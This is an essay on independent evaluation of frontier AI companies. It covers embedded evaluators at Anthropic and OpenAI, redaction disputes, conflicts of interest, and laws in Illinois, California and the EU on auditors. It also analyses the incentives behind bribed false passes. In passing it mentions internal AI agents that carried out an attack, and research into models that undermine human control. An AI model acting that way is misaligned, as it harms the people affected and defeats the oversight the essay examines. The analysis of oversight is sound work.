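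On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give embedded evaluators such as METR continuing, employee-like access (quoted in full in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same kind of access.

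Anthropic announced Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on September 18. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency" of the task, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

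Anthropic's argument about urgency is reasonable, since a pool takes time to set up and models are improving quickly. But Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies had announced a joint business group in December 2025, and WFAE describes the group's purpose as getting more companies to use Anthropic's AI. The press releases about the evaluation work did not mention this potential conflict of interest.

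Accenture as a whole does not depend on Anthropic. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, it would be a small share of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. However, Enron accounted for a similarly small share of Arthur Andersen's revenue, and the danger came from the partners whose careers depended on the account. Faculty's staff could be in the same position, so it matters how Accenture pays and promotes them.

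Also on September 18, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum terms:

- No frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with such a company.
- The evaluator should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

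The letter also called for evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. By mid-October it had more than 200 signatures.

Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic appears to break the letter's rule on other commercial business. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly, which the letter permits unless the amount depends on what Accenture finds. This requirement is weaker than Gujarat's, which bars plants from choosing the auditor they pay.

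### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But in October, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said this was still the case on October 5. By October 8, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

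Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said it usually redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

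The companies have real secrets to protect, and an evaluator who works at one company and then at its rival could unintentionally pass on a training method. Reuters reported that the negotiators had discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once and having company employees watch them work. The ban would protect secrets but limit evaluators' income and experience. An observer from the company could discourage other employees from speaking openly.

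The harder problem is that a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a new training method makes models more deceptive, both the public and competitors have a reason to know about it.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

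METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio is at the lowest level, although it had already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report.

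It makes sense to test a new evaluator's competence and discretion before giving it more access. But the evaluator then has the least freedom when it most wants further access, and the company being tested decides whether to grant it. An outside body could make that decision instead, or Anthropic could publish the conditions for further access in advance.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

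CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. An OpenAI spokesperson said they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

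Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee who tells an evaluator more than company policy allows has both informed the evaluator and broken the policy. Whether the dismissals were justified depends on what the employees shared and whether they had permission, and neither side has settled this in public. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three employees had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation.

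The dismissals could discourage others from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones for messages to outsiders. His account of private conversations is weak evidence of how common the fear is. A written rule on what employees may tell evaluators, with protection for those who follow it, would reduce the risk for everyone involved.

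### What METR could say about Anthropic

On November 5, METR published two reports about Anthropic from an assessment that had begun before the embedding agreement. The reports show how redaction works in practice.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said so at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

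Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The argument is plausible for a report on the speed-up, but it would be weaker if the redacted evidence concerned a failed safeguard, which competitors could not use to build better models.

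In the other report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. Unlike Anthropic, METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### OpenAI's November contracts

On November 16, OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors it named were METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI offered them "deep access" to internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and linked the programme to the voluntary White House accord that AI companies had signed in September.

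The contracts are narrower than Altman's promise of employee-like access. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed. A broader assessment of the company's monitoring depends on OpenAI and METR agreeing on its scope.

Apollo Research's engagement with OpenAI is the longest whose length is public. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the plan, in which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether training encourages models to undermine human control and whether anyone could detect this. Apollo will publish two reports. According to the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but can't request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

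Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over the publication of evidence it has most reason to dislike.

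Apollo can talk freely only to OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, it must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who isn't on the list therefore cannot report a problem to Apollo in confidence. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model of whistleblowing, in which people stay silent if a report exposes its source, suggests that few of these employees would report problems to Apollo.

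Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot with OpenAI starting in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms and states that the access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. It can bring disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

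Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. The public will therefore learn nothing from this pilot about models used like the internal agents that carried out the Hugging Face attack. The board committee will learn about them, but it is part of OpenAI, the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

Goodfire is more like a contractor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to correct faults during training. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. A firm that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values its independence.

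Critics focused on how the contracts fell short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI. All three of the dismissed employees also considered the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge.

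OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. thezvi considers the projects worthwhile and the assessors well chosen, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first task listed in Amodei's pledge.

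### METR's ties to Anthropic

Critics have examined METR's connections most thoroughly because it has the closest access to Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

METR has publicly disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and that it lacks real authority because Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is weakest on this point, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

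The financial ties are less direct. When Anthropic announced its first major funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as another investor. METR lists among its sources of support grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Tallinn, and money from Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded. Some of METR's donors may therefore gain if Anthropic does well, but this does not show that any of them has tried to influence a report.

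Bass (2026) makes a much stronger accusation on social media. He claims that a foundation of the investor Dustin Moskovitz holds more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock and is the main funder of METR and related organisations, which therefore cannot risk harming the company. He says this comes from his own audit, and nobody appears to have verified it. METR does not name the foundation among its funders, but it lists pooled funds without naming their donors. Publishing the names of the largest donors to those funds, and any shares those donors hold in AI companies, would help settle the question.

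The critics also disagree about which way METR is likely to be biased. Gyges worries that it will be too lenient to restrain Anthropic. Bass thinks that METR and Anthropic both profit from exaggerating the dangers of AI. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its November reports, which is some evidence against leniency. The reports would not reassure Bass, who could see a warning about rapid progress as more exaggeration.

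### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, shows why the timing of disclosure matters. The research organisation Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, while earlier models had solved fewer than 2 percent. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

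OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about the company's role, which Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing until around the launch of o3. In January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, acknowledged that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set of problems that the company could not see.

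No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10 percent of the problems. This lower score does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had used a different version with more computing power and the problem sets also differed. But readers of the original result could not take OpenAI's funding and access into account, because the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing them. Disclosure before the first result would have done Epoch little harm and avoided most of the suspicion.

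### Voluntary safeguards

Three documents offer rules that could limit these conflicts. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes audits based on deep access to companies' non-public information, with a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit can support. It includes the conflict-of-interest rules described earlier. Accenture's joint business group would be difficult to reconcile with those rules' restrictions on other services. METR would meet a limit on fees because it charges none, but such a limit would not measure its dependence on access and free computing.

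OpenAI also has influence under the November contracts because it controls staff lists, scope and redactions, and a rule on fees would not change that. *Frontier AI Auditing* and the open letter address this influence more directly by calling for broad access, and the letter also does so by demanding that evaluators control their own findings.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers more of these conditions. It sets minimum operating conditions and asks evaluators to answer questions about how they worked and their conflicts of interest. SecureBio's disclosure about its four days with Astra followed this standard, and Transluce has promised to use it for its OpenAI pilot. A principal who reads that a test lasted four days instead of 20 can give its results less weight.

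The standard relies on evaluators to report on themselves, and the forum's chair works for Transluce, one of the evaluators. An evaluator that ignores the standard loses nothing except perhaps some of its reputation. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes adding an overseer that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation.

The Frontier Model Forum's members are frontier AI companies, and its 2025 report reflects their position. The aims it lists for outside assessments include adding expertise and confirming safety claims. A contractor with close ties to the company can add expertise, as Goodfire may do for OpenAI, but confirmation of safety claims by an evaluator with such ties is worth much less to the public. A company should therefore say which purpose an assessment serves.

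Anthropic has also published its own criteria. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criteria more clearly than Accenture does, but both depend on Anthropic for access.

### Has anyone found corruption?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an outside evaluator of frontier AI knowingly filing a false report in return for a benefit. The conflicts of interest described here are a reason for caution, but the dismissals at OpenAI, the late disclosure about FrontierMath and Accenture's other business with Anthropic do not show that any evaluator misreported a result.

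The clearest evidence that dependence on access can affect a report comes from METR and Redwood's own account of their report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI redacted non-public information from it, and the evaluators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after receiving the company's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing and stood by their findings. But according to The Indian Express, they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

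The evaluators were concerned partly for the public, which would learn less if companies stopped inviting evaluators. The concern still gave them a reason to soften a report, even without a bribe. They disclosed it so that readers could take it into account when judging the report, and a corrupt tester would have had no reason to do that.

The lack of known cases is also only weak evidence that there are none. If evaluators had filed ten false reports, each with an independent 5 percent chance of exposure, there would be about a 60 percent chance that nobody had discovered any of them. The true chance of exposure is unknown but probably low, because few people have the access needed to repeat an embedded assessment. Rechecking METR's November conclusions about Anthropic, for example, would require the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

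## Do current laws make a false pass unprofitable?

When few people can recheck a report, only a heavy penalty will deter a false one. American laws on AI testing provide light penalties or none. The European Union can fine a large developer hundreds of millions but has no equivalent fine for the tester. The table shows the law as of late November 2026.

| Law | Is outside testing compulsory? | Who chooses the tester? | What can the developer lose? | What can the tester lose? |
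|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Nothing under this law |
| California SB 813, signed September 2026 | No | The developer, if it wants an assessment | No fine | Its state designation |
| California AB 1405, signed September 2026 | No | The developer, if it needs an audit | No fine | Its registration |
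| EU AI Act, fines possible since August 2026 | No, but the European Commission can order an evaluation | The Commission, for evaluations it orders | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Nothing under the same article |

### Illinois: compulsory audits and small fines

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

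The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text the state's Senate passed, bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the result. But a developer can still replace an auditor after an unfavourable report, so next year's contract can work as a bribe. The state doesn't license auditors, who only need "demonstrated competence".

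The audit checks paperwork and procedures more than the AI system itself. Each developer writes its own framework for measuring and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks. An honest auditor could therefore approve a developer that followed a weak framework and released an unsafe model.

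Some rules would help expose a dishonest audit. The lead auditor must sign the report and describe the methods and evidence behind it. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and keep the full version until five years after it withdraws the model. The law also protects the developer's risk staff if they report violations to the state. But no official has to recheck any audit, so the chance of catching a dishonest one depends mostly on those employees.

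Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can bring a case (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law does not list a false audit report as a violation in itself, so the Attorney General would have to show, for example, that the developer made a materially false statement about its compliance, broke its own framework or never obtained an independent audit. An auditor who took a bribe would pay no fine under this law, though other laws, such as those against fraud, might apply.

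### California and Connecticut: voluntary testing

California's SB 813 creates a state label for testers, called *independent verification organisations*. By January 1, 2028, a state agency must set the criteria for granting the label and the procedure for revoking it. Reasons for revoking it include misrepresentations in an audit report and conflicts of interest that impair independence. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows these testers to take payment from the company they assess, at market rates and regardless of the result. It also states that no developer has to use one.

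A developer might volunteer for an audit because the law makes it relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm the system caused. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Connecticut offers verified companies a similar advantage. These advantages also make a false pass valuable. If a pass reduced a developer's expected legal costs by 20 million dollars, the developer would have as much reason to buy a false one as in the running example, even though it could release the system without a pass.

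California's other law, AB 1405, covers anyone who audits whether an AI company's controls meet state law. From January 1, 2029, auditors must register before selling or carrying out such an audit, and the public will be able to report misconduct through the register's website. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor who breaks the rules can be removed from the register and referred to the Attorney General.

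An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while working on the audit. Even the longer ban would not have covered the official in Tirole's example, whom the contractor hired two years later.

The threat of losing its registration can deter a testing firm from taking a small bribe, much as the threat of losing its reputation can. But if losing registration cost the firm 150 million in future business, as in the earlier example on reputation, and nobody paid a fine, the threat would deter a false pass worth 150 million only if detection were certain. The firm would probably lose less than that, since it could still work elsewhere after being removed from California's register.

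Connecticut's governor signed its pilot scheme into law on June 2, 2026, as LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026) records. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five testers, and a policy institute will evaluate the results, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). That summary mentions no penalty for a false report. Fathom, a group that campaigns for such schemes, says the pilot is voluntary and testers will assess products against state standards. Common standards prevent testers from competing by offering an easier test.

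In a pool of five, one corrupt tester would also be enough to make reports worthless in the running example, because that tester would make up 20 percent of the pool and the threshold is 14 percent.

### The European Union: an overseer with its own tests

The EU AI Act covers *general-purpose models*, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them and document the results, but they may do this themselves. A voluntary code of practice also calls for its signatories to use outside evaluators in many cases.

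The European Commission can then check the developer's work. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts independent of AI developers to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. This resembles the recheck in the running example, and the developer doesn't choose the rechecker.

However, the Commission does not have to recheck a fixed share of models. It can recheck a model when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate serious risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It therefore decides case by case, which theory suggests will leave some bribery undeterred. A published commitment to evaluate a random share of models each year would make the threat of a recheck more credible.

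Under Article 101, a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These violations include supplying misleading information in response to a formal request, so a developer that knowingly handed over a false test report could face a fine. The article does not apply to the testers that developers hire.

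### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in the US Congress in July 2026. The bill would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months. Kalkar and colleagues report that the Department of Commerce would license the testers. The bill has not become law, so it does not yet deter false passes.

A separate federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also require assessments twice a year. It would protect testers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so honest testers would no longer have to fear ruin over a mistake, though bribed ones could still be sued. But wilful misconduct is hard to prove when a result depends on judgement, so the immunity could also protect some bribed testers. The draft would also override some state laws.

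In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that broke it would risk only its reputation and its relations with the government. Kalkar and colleagues worry that such self-regulation will reduce the value of independent testing.

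### How likely would detection have to be?

Under the no-bribery condition, a false pass stops being profitable when the detection probability reaches the gain divided by the total penalty. Take a developer with a turnover of 20 billion dollars, which could face an EU fine of up to 600 million. If a false pass is worth 150 million to it, the break-even detection probability is

150 / 600 = 25%

The gain of 150 million is assumed, not taken from a real case. A developer of this size takes in that much in less than three days, so a false pass that avoided a long delay could be worth more.

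The 25 percent figure also holds only if the Commission imposes the full fine every time someone exposes a false pass. If the average fine were 200 million, the probability of detection would have to reach 75 percent. If it were below 150 million, even certain detection would not be enough.

In Illinois, the same false pass would cost the developer at most $1 million for a first violation. The break-even probability of exposure is 150 / 1, or 15,000 percent, so even if exposure were certain, the developer would keep $149 million of its gain, or $147 million under the $3 million maximum for later violations. A court might count one false pass as several violations, such as a false statement, a broken framework, a defective publication and a missing independent audit. Four violations would raise the maximum to $10 million, still far below the $150 million gain.

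The next table compares the maximum fines in millions of dollars, with one euro counted as one dollar. The last column shows the largest gain that each fine would deter if the chance of detection were 14 percent, as in the running example.

| Maximum fine | Detection needed for a gain of 20 | Detection needed for a gain of 150 | Largest gain deterred at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, turnover of 20 billion: 600 | 3% | 25% | 84 |
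| EU, turnover of 2 billion: 60 | 33% | Impossible | 8.4 |
| EU, turnover of 500 million or less: 15 | Impossible | Impossible | 2.1 |
| Illinois, later violation: 3 | Impossible | Impossible | 0.42 |
| Illinois, first violation: 1 | Impossible | Impossible | 0.14 |

A fine based on turnover works best against established companies. A young developer with little revenue may gain just as much from a false pass as an established one, especially if it is about to raise money from investors.

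These fines punish the developer for breaching a duty, not for the false pass itself, so the authorities have to prove the breach separately. If they could prove a breach in only half the cases where someone exposed a false pass, the break-even detection probability in the EU example would double to 50 percent.

Besides fines, a developer may face lost customers, lawsuits from victims, and a Commission order to withdraw its model. If exposure cost the developer its entire gain of 150 million as well as the Illinois fine of $1 million, detection would still have to reach 99 percent to make a false pass unprofitable, because losing the gain only returns the developer to where it started. If the tester also lost future business worth 150 million, 50 percent would be enough.

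More rechecks would help where penalties are already large. If rechecks expose 70 percent of the false passes they cover, the EU would have to recheck about 36 percent of passes to deter a gain of 150 million. Even if Illinois rechecked every audit, it would need total penalties of about 214 million to deter the same gain.

### Separating who pays from who tests

Higher fines would not stop developers from choosing lenient testers. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that developers be required to pay into a fund that would choose and pay the tester. Kalkar and Chowdhury belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and the company Humane Intelligence, so they have a stake in how this field is funded.

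A law would require developers to pay before testing begins. Each fee would reflect the expected work, based on factors such as how many families of models the developer has, how often it changes them and how complex they are to assess. Smaller companies would pay less, and companies that use AI systems would later contribute too.

American law already requires companies to fund some oversight. Listed companies and brokerage firms pay fees that fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their clinical trials. Voluntary funding is less secure. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions on users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

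A *fund administrator* would hold the money. It would sit within the body that decides which testers qualify, but under separate management, and neither developers nor testers could help to govern it. A public body would approve its fees and budget, and an independent auditor would check its accounts every year. The administrator would divide the money between five accounts:

- ordinary evaluations
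- a protected reserve for repeat tests and investigations after incidents
- shared methods, training and grants for new testers
- public reports on findings across many evaluations
- administration, including security and appeals

The protected reserve that Kalkar and colleagues propose could solve the commitment problem that weakens rechecks elsewhere, because neither the companies that pay nor the original tester could veto a repeat test. But the proposal would release the money only in response to documented risks or evidence. Also setting aside part of it for random rechecks would deter more false reports.

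Testers would apply for an assignment by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the access they need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first reject technically inadequate plans, then compare the costs of the rest. If several testers qualified, the committee would choose among them by rotation or competition. The developer could object to a tester who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked relevant skills, but could not pick a replacement.

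The administrator would pay the tester in stages, for example when it finished collecting data, delivered its evidence and submitted its final report. Payment would depend on following the approved plan. The tester would get no more for a favourable result or for finding more faults, so the payments would not reward false passes or false fails.

Kalkar and colleagues would let the results of quality reviews influence future assignments, rather than tie pay to accuracy as Gujarat did. That seems reasonable for AI, where two honest experts may disagree. But it deters bribery only if assignments are profitable enough to be worth keeping, and competition on cost would reduce that profit. The administrator could avoid this by fixing the fee and letting testers compete on the quality of their plans.

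Current arrangements are also weak on testers' access to information. Under the proposal, an arbitrator would settle disputes about access, and the decision would bind both sides. If important information were still missing, the tester could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer could no longer obtain a pass by withholding unfavorable evidence.

The fund would make bribery harder to arrange and could make exposure more likely, but it would not raise the penalty for a false pass. A $3 million fine would not deter a false pass worth $150 million, even if detection were certain. Illinois would need both a better way to assign auditors and much larger penalties.

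### Objections to a pooled fund

California's government estimated that running a register of AI auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That estimate was for an earlier version of the law and did not include testing. If a fund commissioned two assessments a year for each of six developers, repeated one in five, and paid an assumed $5 million per assessment, the testing would cost $72 million a year, or $12 million per developer.

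This is less than 0.1 percent of turnover for a developer with $20 billion a year, but 2.4 percent for one just above the Illinois threshold of $500 million. A sliding scale would help smaller developers, but larger ones would then subsidise tests of their competitors.

Delay may be a bigger problem than the fee. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading AI companies release a new model about every two months. If inviting plans and choosing a tester took four weeks, that would use almost half of the time between releases. The fund could approve a group of testers in advance and draw one when a model was ready, though it would have to keep the draw secret until then.

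A fund can change who hires the few qualified experts, but it cannot quickly increase their number. If only three testers are qualified to assess biological risks, a developer will soon be tested by the same one again, which makes collusion easier.

Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training and let specialists work together under one responsible organisation. They would also bar testers from advising companies they assess for pay or holding shares in them. These bans would further reduce the number of available testers in the short term. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established the criteria or institutions needed to certify AI evaluators, and they recommend introducing requirements in stages. A state that made pooled testing compulsory before there were enough testers might have to approve weak testers or delay safe systems.

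A developer that wants a false pass now has to find a lenient tester. If a committee assigned testers from a pool, the developer could try to influence the committee instead. A corrupt committee could send every unsafe system to the same lenient tester, and every report would still look independent.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that committee members disclose conflicts of interest and withdraw from decisions where they have one. Companies could offer technical advice but could not vote. These rules address direct influence, but members could still hope for industry jobs after their terms end. The committee could also face political pressure. For example, fees from companies did not protect the accounting board from cuts by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a body outside government might be safer in some circumstances.

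Some ways of assigning testers are easier to capture than others. A committee that weighs experience and expertise can always justify choosing a friendly tester. Rotation leaves less room for favouritism, but a developer that knows whose turn is next can time its submission to get the tester it prefers. The committee could instead decide only which testers qualify, and a public lottery could choose among them, much as software now assigns auditors in Gujarat. A corrupt committee could still exclude strict testers from the lottery, so another body would need to review the exclusions.
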